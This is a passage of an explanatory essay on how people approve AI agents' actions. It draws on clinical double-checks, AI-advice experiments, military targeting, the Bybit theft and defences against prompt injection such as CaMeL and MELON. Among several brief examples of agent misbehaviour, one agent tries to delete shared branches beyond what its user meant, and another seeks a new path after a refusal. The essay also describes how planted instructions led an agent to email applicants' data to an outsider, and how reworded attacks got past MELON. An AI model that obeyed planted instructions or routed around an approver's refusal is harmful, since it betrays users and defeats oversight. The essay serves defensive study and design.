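The most obvious difference is the number of checks. According to Anthropic, each developer makes dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Volunteers in the invoice experiment took 33 seconds with the most helpful prompt, and at that rate 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. At the 6.4 minutes a second nurse in Sydney spent on each check, they would take nearly 11 hours. Anyone who compares an approver to a nurse who works out every dose again therefore has to specify which of the 100 actions deserve that much checking.

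Most actions by AI agents probably don't need an independent double check. Unlike an injection, an edit to a file can usually be reversed, because the software keeps earlier versions. Anthropic's automatic mode allows such edits without a check and uses its checker only for riskier actions, such as commands that reach outside the project. This resembles ISMP's short list of dangerous medicines more than a rule to double check everything, and a developer who quickly approves harmless edits may be using their attention sensibly.

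The approver may also be unable to work out the right answer. Two nurses checking a dose have similar training, and the order leads to one correct dose. In the Python experiment, beginners corrected 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers corrected 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. One participant admitted that he accepted code after running its tests because he didn't understand all of it. Requiring him to derive the result first would mean asking him to do a job he gave the agent because he couldn't do it himself.

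Some tasks have no single right answer. Magentic-UI users asked how much they would save with annual passes to an aquarium whose ticket prices varied from day to day. Three participants noticed the variation, and each wanted a different calculation. People also changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found.

The person who approves an agent's action is often the one who gave the instruction, a role like the prescriber's. This should help, because the user knows best what she wanted, but requests to agents are often vaguer than medication orders. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine. Rereading the request would not have settled which she meant. The approver has to consult her own intention,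 and she may not have formed one until the approval prompt appeared.

Some causes of poor checking on wards depend on the first checker being a person. People don't worry about annoying an agent or defer to its seniority. Two people who sign for a dose can share the blame, whereas a developer may remain answerable for whatever they allow. But habit and trust in a reliable partner can also develop with an AI. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking less once the system had done well. Later inspectors in Conte and Jacobs's proofreading experiment also checked less when the person before them was reliable. It is less clear whether social loafing carries over, because laboratory studies found it mainly among people who thought they were sharing a task with another person.

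An agent can also fail in ways that a colleague rarely does. Under prompt injection, its proposal and its explanation may both serve an attacker, so a fluent reason is no evidence of good intent. When a nurse's colleague won't sign, the two go back to the chart together, whereas an agent looks for another path after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. If the new path is safer, the refusal has worked, but the agent may also soon propose the same bad action as a different command.

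## Working out the action before seeing the proposal

The nurse who re-derived the dose for the 12 kg child went to the chart before she looked at the syringe, so she had her own figure to compare with her colleague's. Someone approving an agent's action can work the same way:

1. The approver reads the original request and looks up any facts she needs in sources that the agent can't change.
2. She writes down the action she expects, or its most important values.
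3. The software shows her the agent's proposal and marks each difference from what she wrote.
4. She goes back to the sources to settle the differences, and allows the action only once she knows which version is right.

Writing the values down matters because people can easily persuade themselves that they had expected whatever they see. The sources have to be out of the agent's reach because an attacker may have planted text in the material it read. A difference between the approver's values and the proposal is only a reason to look again, since the approver may have made the mistake.

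Until the agent has made its proposal, it shouldn't see the values the approver has worked out. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 doctors in which an AI system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. The transcripts suggested that it did not always do so and that its analysis drifted towards the doctor's. An agent that adapted to the approver in this way would hide the differences she needs to see.

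### A payment, a deletion and a code change

Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay a supplier for twelve office chairs. The approver opens the purchase order, which gives a price of £185 a chair, and works out the amount:

- 12 × £185 = £2,220
- £2,220 + 20% tax = £2,664

She takes the supplier's account number from the company's own records. The agent has read an emailed invoice with a different account number.

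| | Approver's values | Agent's proposal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Hartley Office Supplies | Hartley Office Supplies | |
| Amount | £2,664 | £2,664 | |
| Account ending | 4471 | 9038 | Yes |

A confirm-only approver would probably compare the proposal with the invoice and find that everything matches, because the agent copied the details from the invoice. An approver who worked out the payment details herself beforehand has one difference to resolve, the bank account. The supplier may really have changed banks, so she calls to check, using the phone number in the company's records rather than the one on the invoice.

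Suppose that on 7 October 2026 a developer asks an agent to delete a server's log files from before July. The server saves one file a day and the oldest dates from 1 January, so the agent should delete 181 files. It proposes a command that deletes files last changed more than 90 days ago. On 7 October, that command would also delete the files from the first eight days of July, making 189 in total. Few people would notice this by reading the command. The approver would notice it if, before running the command, the software listed the files it would delete and compared the list with the folder, cut-off date and number of files she had written down.

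A handful of values determines each of these actions almost completely, so the approver can reconstruct them in a few minutes. A 400-line code change is different. If the request is to let customers download their invoices, thousands of different programs would satisfy it, and an approver who wrote one of them first would be doing the agent's job. She can still write down limits before she sees the code:

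- The change may touch the invoice page and its tests, and no other files.
- It may not alter the login, the payment system or the database.
- It may add one library for making documents, and no other outside software.
- It may not send data to any new destination.

She can also work out a result or two that correct code must produce, such as a £70 balance on a £100 invoice with a £30 refund. The limits would expose an agent that had loosened the login rules to get a test to pass. They would not expose a mistake inside the invoice page, though one of her worked results might. Someone would still have to read the code, which would be a confirm-only check.

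### Experiments on who decides first

Most research on the order of human and machine judgement has used AI systems that give advice, such as a diagnosis, rather than agents that ask permission to act. These experiments show how much an AI's answer influences people who see it first, and the effect extends beyond experts' decisions. In an experiment with shoppers, *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of a product's reviews swayed people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews themselves had the same influence in either order.

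Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals, pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked.

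When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, the right one was found by 8% of people who saw its suggestion straight away, 27% of those using one of the three designs, and 49% of those who had no AI. The 27% pools the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so there is no separate figure for deciding first. But if the people who answered first did about as well as the others in the pool, many of them must have given up a right answer when they saw the AI's wrong one.

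Experts behaved differently in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. Those who went first agreed with the AI slightly less often (on 89% of findings, against 91%). After seeing the AI's assessment, they revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the diagnoses that had differed from the AI's.

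That stubbornness helped the radiologists a little when the AI was wrong and hurt them a little when it was right. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, deciding first did not improve their overall accuracy. The AI's assessment mostly influenced findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, deciding first made almost no difference.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

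*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence for deciding first. The experiment asked 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Those with AI advice received six good recommendations and six that were polished but wrong. When the advice was wrong, trainees who judged first answered correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. The trainees who judged first did about as well as a group without AI, so they seem to have avoided most of the harm. When the advice was good, the order made no significant difference.

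Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a design closer to the procedure for approvers. Eighty-six people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own, and overall they did no better than when the AI's answer was visible from the start.

| Experiment | AI answers that were wrong | People right when the AI was wrong: advice first | Same: own answer first | People right overall: advice first | Same: own answer first |
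|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (three designs pooled) | 25% | 8% | 27% | 56% | 57% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 6% | 62% | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| Yan | 50% | 37% | 54% | 52% | 59% |
| Kokje and colleagues | 7.5% | 72% | 62% | 92% | 93% |

The wrong-advice figures in the second row cover only the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree. The last row and Yan's overall figures are calculated from the published percentages.

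Deciding first clearly improved the overall result only in Yan's experiment, where half of the advice was wrong. People would soon stop using an agent whose proposals were wrong that often. The columns on wrong advice matter more for approving agents' actions, because approval is meant to stop the occasional bad action. In three of the four experiments, people handled wrong advice better when they decided first, but in the face-matching experiment they handled it worse.

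The participants' errors explain the exception. In 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the participant had independently made the same mistake, so the software found no contradiction and raised no alarm. In another 12%, the participant was right at first and then gave in to the AI. People who saw the AI's answer from the start were wrong in 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so seeing it had hardly misled them.

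The shared mistakes also show that two checkers who work independently can still tend to get the same cases wrong. The participants' first answers were wrong for 26% of the face pairs that the AI got wrong, but for only 11% of those it got right. Some pairs were hard for both. The pharmacists in Kim's study showed nearly the same pattern with look-alike pills before they saw any advice.

Other recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing any AI output. On the final diagnosis and next steps,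 the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so most of its influence was good.

### How to settle a disagreement

In most of these experiments, people who disagreed with the AI had to choose between the two answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a different method, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person casts the deciding vote if they disagree. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos.

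The vote was right more often than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But the gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the vote did about 12 points worse than people with advice, because the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The vote still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

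An organisation that reviews agents' actions mainly to stop the rare bad one should therefore not settle differences between a reviewer and an agent by asking a colleague for a quick vote. In the payment example, a colleague who looked at the same invoice might well side with the agent. Phoning the supplier brings in new information, as the nurses' return to the chart did. None of these experiments gave people a comparable way to get new information.

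### Time and dislike

Deciding first added little time in most of these studies. Fogliato's radiologists spent an average of 189 seconds on an image when they assessed it before seeing the AI's assessment, and 191 when they saw the AI's assessment immediately. Everett's doctors took 688 seconds a case when the AI came second and 631 when it came first. That difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of lung scans, reports that reading the scan before seeing the AI's marks took about 78 seconds longer per case, but this could also be due to chance.

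These figures are a poor guide to how much time approvers would need. A radiologist has to examine the X-ray anyway, so reversing the order adds almost no time. But an approver who now glances at a command for a few seconds would have to do work that she doesn't currently do.

Users were lukewarm about the three designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with those designs and 3.78 with immediate advice, which was not a significant difference, but they found the designs significantly more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, though the average ratings differed little. Individuals who liked and trusted the system more did tend to do worse when it was wrong. Fogliato's radiologists considered the AI less useful when they saw its advice second.

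In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their counts improved more when they used the AI to review their finished work, but this took longer, and most preferred to have its help from the start. By contrast, nearly all of Everett's doctors enjoyed working with the AI in either order.

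### What it would cost

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose an agent makes 400 proposals a day that need approval. Confirming one takes 15 seconds, and reconstructing one takes 5 minutes, including the comparison.

- Confirming all 400 takes 1.7 hours.
- Reconstructing all 400 takes 33 hours, or more than four people's working days.
- Reconstructing the riskiest tenth takes 3.3 hours. Confirming the other 360 takes another 1.5 hours.

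The value of the extra time depends on how many bad actions it stops. Suppose 4 of the 400 proposals are bad and 3 of those 4 are in the riskiest tenth. Suppose also that an approver catches 70% of bad proposals by reconstructing and 15% by confirming, which is close to the share that Anthropic's testers refused.

| Method | Hours a day | Bad actions caught, of 4 | Extra hours for each extra catch |
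|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 1.7 | 0.6 | |
| Reconstruct everything | 33.3 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Reconstruct the riskiest tenth, confirm the rest | 4.8 | 2.25 | 2 |

Reconstructing the riskiest tenth gives most of the benefit in a small part of the time, but only because the organisation can tell which proposals are risky. If it picked the 40 proposals at random, they would contain 0.4 bad ones on average, and each extra bad proposal caught would again take 14 hours.

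The 70% is the weakest assumption. In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best prompt refused about 76% of wrong actions, but they did not write down their own expectations first. The experiments with AI advice suggest that an approver might write down the right values and then abandon them after seeing the agent's version.

### Skill and false alarms

A person can work out an action for herself only if she understands the task. In Berger's datasets, the vote did worse than explained AI advice at spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people were hardly better than chance. In Yan's experiment, trainees who scored higher on the unaided practice scenarios were much more likely to be right later. Buçinca and colleagues found that their designs most helped people who enjoy mental effort.

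Even experienced reviewers have reason to work out the action before seeing the proposal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In Westbrook's simulation, too, the nurses who gained from a colleague's independent check were the experienced ones.

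Approvers will also make mistakes in their own reconstructions. If the approver in the invented example writes a wrong value for one good proposal in ten, reconstructing the riskiest 40 produces about 4 false alarms a day and 2 real ones, which is manageable. If she reconstructed all 400, she would have about 40 false alarms for every 3 real ones, and would soon learn that a difference between her value and the proposal's usually means she misread something. She might then correct her own figure without going back to the source.

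### Drift back to confirmation

That would turn the procedure into a confirm-only check that takes more typing. Nurses on the Sydney wards were clearly instructed to check independently but almost never did. There are early signs of the same problem with AI. All six of Everett's participants who departed from the instructions were among the 43 who were supposed to decide first, and some of them gave the AI the case without their own answers.

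A hospital policy can't stop a nurse from seeing the syringe in her colleague's hand, but software can hide an AI agent's proposal until the approver has entered her own values for the action. It can't make her work those values out, though. She might enter "pay the supplier", which any payment to that supplier would match, or ask another AI for the answer. Requiring an amount and an account number prevents the vague entry, but she could still get both from another AI.

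When the software asks the approver for the details of a payment, it also reveals that the agent has proposed one, and she may not ask whether it should be made. She could avoid this by writing down what she expects when she gives the agent its task, such as one payment of £2,664 to a particular supplier. The software would then interrupt her only if an action differed from this. This would also take less of her time, but it suits only tasks whose steps she can foresee, and Magentic-UI users often changed their goals once they saw what the agent had found.

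### Choosing the actions that qualify

An agent shouldn't decide which of its own actions are risky, since a mistaken or manipulated agent would misjudge the risk too. Fixed rules are safer. They could cover irreversible actions, payments above a certain amount, messages to people outside the organisation, and changes to access permissions. They should also apply to totals, because fifty payments of £50 can do as much damage as one of £2,500 without reaching a limit of £1,000.

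Whether an approver should work out the action first depends on the effort this takes as well as the risk. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. When checking is as hard as solving, the approver loses little by working out the answer first. An account number, for example, must come from the company's records either way. Payments, deletions and changes of access therefore suit the procedure well, but large code changes suit it badly even when they are risky.

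Approvers could also ask for a reconstruction only when something bothers them, as nurses in Sydney did with their optional checks, but they would then miss bad proposals that look fine. In another of Kokje's experiments, people could choose when to see the AI's answer. They requested it for about a quarter of the pairs, followed it more readily than people who saw it automatically, and were no more accurate overall.

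### Targets under a deadline

Military commanders who approve strikes have strong reasons to check carefully but sometimes little time to do it. The US military's main AI system for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, identifies possible targets and recommends weapons. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports the military's position that commanders always make the final decision. It also cites the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army targeter who had been sceptical of the system but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the software had picked each target.

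According to Manson, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to a Washington Post report cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Singh, in *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, cites the Financial Times for the claim that AI could cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes or seconds.

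These counts are not enough to work out how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that would be the time for each target only if one person approved them all in sequence. Twenty teams working around the clock would have nearly half an hour for each, and planners may have studied many of the targets long before the war. The counts do show that the pressure is real. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting with AI may outpace people's ability to verify the targets.

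In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants gave more weight to the AI's estimate when they were short of time. This suggests that an approver facing a deadline, who already has less time to form her own view, will also rely more on the AI's.

In the worst known error of the war's first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The error had little to do with speed. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had set the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed people rather than AI for the outdated data, and in March it was still unclear whether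 AI had played any part in choosing the target.

If those accounts are right, a second person who re-derived the coordinates from the same database would have arrived at the same building, just as a wrong weight on the child's chart would have misled even the careful nurse. The check needed another source, such as the school's website, its active social media presence, or satellite images, which showed the wall. According to Singh, a former defence official said that the site may have been on target lists for years, which would have left time to consult these sources.

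For most strikes, the work divides by how early a person could do it:

| Question | When a person could answer it without the AI's proposal |
|---|---|
| What is the building used for now? | Weeks or months ahead, from recent images and public sources |
| Which schools, hospitals and homes are close by? | Weeks or months ahead, with a second look on the day |
| What does the image show? | In seconds or minutes, if the analyst describes it before seeing the software's label |
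| Are civilians there at this moment? | Only just before the strike, and only if a camera or observer can see the place |
| How much harm to civilians is acceptable? | Limits ahead of time, and the final judgement on the day |

When the target is a fixed building, the approver can do nearly all of this work in advance and only has to check at the deadline whether anything has changed. Much less can be done in advance for a moving vehicle. As with the 400-line code change, a commander can state the area, the kinds of target and the limit on civilian harm beforehand, but not the target itself. An analyst could still take ten seconds to write "white lorry, two people" before the software shows its own label. The director of one Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage, so the analyst's description and the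 label may often differ.

Preparation also goes out of date. The information about the Minab base may have been correct when somebody first recorded it. Commanders could keep a record of when a person last confirmed each building's use from a source outside the target database. They could then hold back targets whose confirmation was too old until someone checked them properly, however quickly the other targets moved ahead.

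## Tampered proposals and automatic re-derivation

Nobody planted the outdated record that apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab, and the first nurse read 21 kg by mistake. But when an adversary chooses the error, a checker's usual detection rate no longer predicts how often she will catch it. Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of accidental wrong payments and misses the 10% that go to an account in a familiar company's name. A thief who knows this will use a familiar name every time, and she will miss all of his payments.

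Prompt injection gives an attacker this kind of choice over what an AI agent proposes. The attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads while working for somebody else, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate command. For example, an agent should obey the line "Send the completed report to the address below" in a document if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user only asked for a summary. A checker therefore has to know what the user asked for, and can't rely on the agent's explanation, which may also serve the attacker.

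### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. At least three people had approved the transaction that allowed the theft. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed it for the security firm NCC Group in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after at least three authorised people had signed. The signers reviewed each transaction on a website run by a company called Safe. They could then sign on a hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds a person's secret key. According to Rivas and colleagues, the theft went as follows:

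1. The thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code. The site still worked normally for all of Safe's other customers.
2. When a Bybit signer reviewed a routine transfer, the page showed that transfer but sent a different transaction for signature.
3. The page then put the original details back beside the new signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
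4. Once they had three signatures, the thieves submitted the hidden transaction. It gave them control of the wallet, and they emptied it.

Rivas and colleagues inferred the third step from the altered code, because Safe no longer gives out the stored records. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises one signer's account that supports this inference. He said that all the signers had seen the correct address and transaction data on Safe's page.

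The security firm Sygnia also traced the theft to Safe and found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Bybit's statement saying the same would be weak evidence alone, but Safe confirmed the findings. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the altered code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft.

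### Why three approvers were no better than one

If three independent people each miss a wrong address 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. That calculation only works for errors the signers can see. Nothing on the page at Bybit was wrong, so anyone who relied on it was certain to miss the error, and thirty signers would have done no better than three. Their checks were completely dependent, as was the check by the colleague who heard "21 kilos".

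The hardware wallets were the one part of the process that the website didn't control. A hardware wallet can show what it is about to sign, but the signer in CertiK's account said he had not checked the data on his. Having three signers would have helped if all of them had checked. If each had a 20% chance of noticing something wrong, for example, there would have been a 49% chance that at least one would.

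The tampering would have been hard to notice. Some devices show each field of a transaction, while others show only a code, and Rivas and colleagues do not know which kind the signers used. Even when the fields are shown, most are long strings of digits. The most telling difference was in the field for the type of operation, which had changed from 0 to 1. This meant the wallet would run another program with its own authority instead of just sending money. But Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction of that type on 14 January, so a 1 was not suspicious in itself. A signer who had worked out beforehand that this transfer should have a 0 would have had a value to compare it with.

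### A fingerprint from a separate device

A signer can compare the whole transaction at once by using its fingerprint, also known as a hash. This is a short code that a fixed formula computes from all the details, including the recipient, the amount and the type of operation. The same details always give the same code, and a change to a single digit gives a completely different one. The signer could use it like this:

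1. She enters the details of the transfer she intends on a separate device that doesn't use Safe's website, and the device computes the fingerprint.
2. She starts to sign, and reads the fingerprint of the waiting transaction on her hardware wallet.
3. She signs only if the two codes match.

At Bybit, the separate device would have computed the code for a routine transfer, while the hardware wallet would have shown the code for the transaction that gave the thieves control. The signer could have stopped the theft by noticing that the codes differed, without understanding any of the transaction's fields.

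The method works only if the hardware wallet can show the fingerprint, because the thieves controlled everything on the website, including any code it displayed. The signer also has to start from the transfer she intends. If she had downloaded the altered transaction from Safe and computed its fingerprint, the codes would have matched. A match means only that two sets of details are identical, so a signer who had entered the account number from a forged invoice would also see a match.

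Safe has since added a similar comparison to its own servers, which now refuse a proposed transaction if its fingerprint and signature don't match its details. If Rivas and colleagues are right about the third step, this would have stopped the theft after the first signature, because the page had combined the original details with a signature for something else. But thieves can adapt to a new check in a way that an accidental error can't. These thieves controlled the page, so they might have got around the check by letting Safe store the real transaction and altering only what the other signers saw.

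Rivas and colleagues suggest two other protections. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that could only send money, so that no signature could have handed over control. It could also have run its own service to check every transaction against fixed rules. Both would work even if every signer was careless.

### Planning before reading

Since nobody can reconstruct every action by hand, some developers have built software that works out the action, or tests the agent's version of it, automatically. One such system is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

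1. One language model reads the user's request, but none of the emails, web pages or files that the task involves. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. Another program runs the plan and calls the tools it needs, such as email or a calendar.
3. If a step requires somebody to understand untrusted text, a second language model reads the text and returns a value, such as an email address. This model can't use any tools, and the first model never sees the value.
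4. The program labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the program applies rules to the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The first model resembles an approver who writes down the payment she expects before she sees the agent's proposal. A planted instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the instruction.

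A planted value can still do harm. In the office-chair example, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the account number and pay the supplier. Nothing in the invoice could add a second payment, but the money would still go to the account ending 9038. CaMeL would prevent this only if it had a rule against paying an account number that came from an email. Such a rule checks where the number came from but not whether it is right, much as a barcode scanner checks a drug's packet but not what is in the syringe.

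CaMeL also trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker could trick a user into pasting in a malicious request, which CaMeL would then use to make its plan. They work for a small security firm that proposes its own additions to the system.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces, with planted instructions in some of the material. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents that pass work to one another, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

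| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without rules about labels, so these figures measure only the protection from fixing the plan. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

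In a second set of 112 tasks without attacks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planning model has to write instructions for handling results it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can open a file, notice that the dates are in an unexpected format and adjust.

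Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that a developer using GPT-5.5 would give up usefulness and gain no measurable security, because their attacks were the same for every model. When other researchers tailored attacks to each model, at least some succeeded against every leading model tested.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the way one agent passed work to another. In a demonstration, a user asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to a third. The third agent's planning model treated the whole message, including an instruction planted in the data, as its user's request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent made its own plan, but the third based its plan on a contaminated request.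 When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass such data separately, where the planning model couldn't see it, no attack succeeded. This lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

Fixing the plan in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the next click depends on what the last one brought up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their performance under this restriction, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. The planning model writes branches into the plan ("if a login page appears, do this"), and an attacker can try to push the agent into the branch that suits him without changing the plan itself.

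A fixed plan can also be checked before the agent does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues built software that examines every path through a CaMeL plan. In their example, a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. The new software detects it at the start and prompts the planning model to repair the plan. It deliberately handles loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

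### Running the task again with the request hidden

MELON, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, introduced, lets the agent read whatever it likes and then tests each action it proposes. It reverses the independent double check by giving a second run the material but hiding the user's request:

1. The agent works on the user's request as usual and proposes its next action.
2. The software gives the same language model everything the agent has read so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it.
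3. It keeps a list of every action that this second run tries to take. The list matters because the two runs may respond to a planted instruction at different times.
4. It compares the agent's proposed action with the list, and stops the agent if any of them is similar enough.

A user might ask for a summary of an email, and the agent might propose a bank transfer. If the model also tries to make the transfer in the second run, without the user's request, the instruction must have come from the email, because an action that depends on the request should disappear when the request is removed.

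Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models and four kinds of attack:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without MELON | With MELON | Ordinary tasks completed without MELON | With MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

With GPT-4o, MELON raised a false alarm on 9 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions on an outside page, such as a to-do list, so the action did come from the page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are dangerous anyway. That is a reasonable warning, but the agent would still refuse to carry out a to-do list that the user had written herself. When Zhu and colleagues combined MELON with repeating the user's request after the outside material, GPT-4o completed 76.3% of ordinary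 tasks and only 0.3% of attacks succeeded. MELON roughly doubles the cost of running the model.

The researchers examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the agent took no harmful action but told the user something that served the attacker, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON missed these because it compares only actions. It would also miss the false account number in the office-chair example if the invoice contained no instructions. With the user's request hidden, the model would have no reason to pay anybody, so MELON would attribute the payment to the user's request.

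Chang and colleagues later tested both systems against a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. None of 40 attacks from AgentDojo succeeded, even without a defence. They then altered the attacks so that, among other changes, the planted text stayed on the user's topic and aimed to change the contents of an action instead of adding a new one:

- Without a defence, 7 of the 40 succeeded.
- With MELON, 8 succeeded.
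- With CaMeL, 1 succeeded, but the agent completed only 11 of the 40 tasks.
- With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions, 3 succeeded and the agent completed 36 tasks.

With only forty cases, the difference between CaMeL's one failure and PromptArmor's three could be due to chance. MELON's result is more informative because MELON had stopped nearly all of the original attacks on older models but made no difference to these. Its earlier success rate applied to the attacks its designers had tested, and attackers can use others.

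### How independent a second program can be

Zhu and colleagues describe MELON's protection as provable. Their proof assumes many hidden runs, each with a different neutral task, that vote on whether an action is suspicious. With 100 runs and some assumed averages, they put the chance of a wrong verdict at no more than 1.8 in 10,000, though their formula gives 3.4 in 10,000. The formula treats the runs as independent, but all 100 would use the same language model to read the same text. In their tests, MELON let through between 0.95% and 1.43% of attacks, depending on which of five neutral tasks it used. They do not report whether the same attacks got through with all five tasks, which would determine how much voting helps.

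Engineers had made a similar assumption about ordinary software. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and the computer accepts the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification for a small anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

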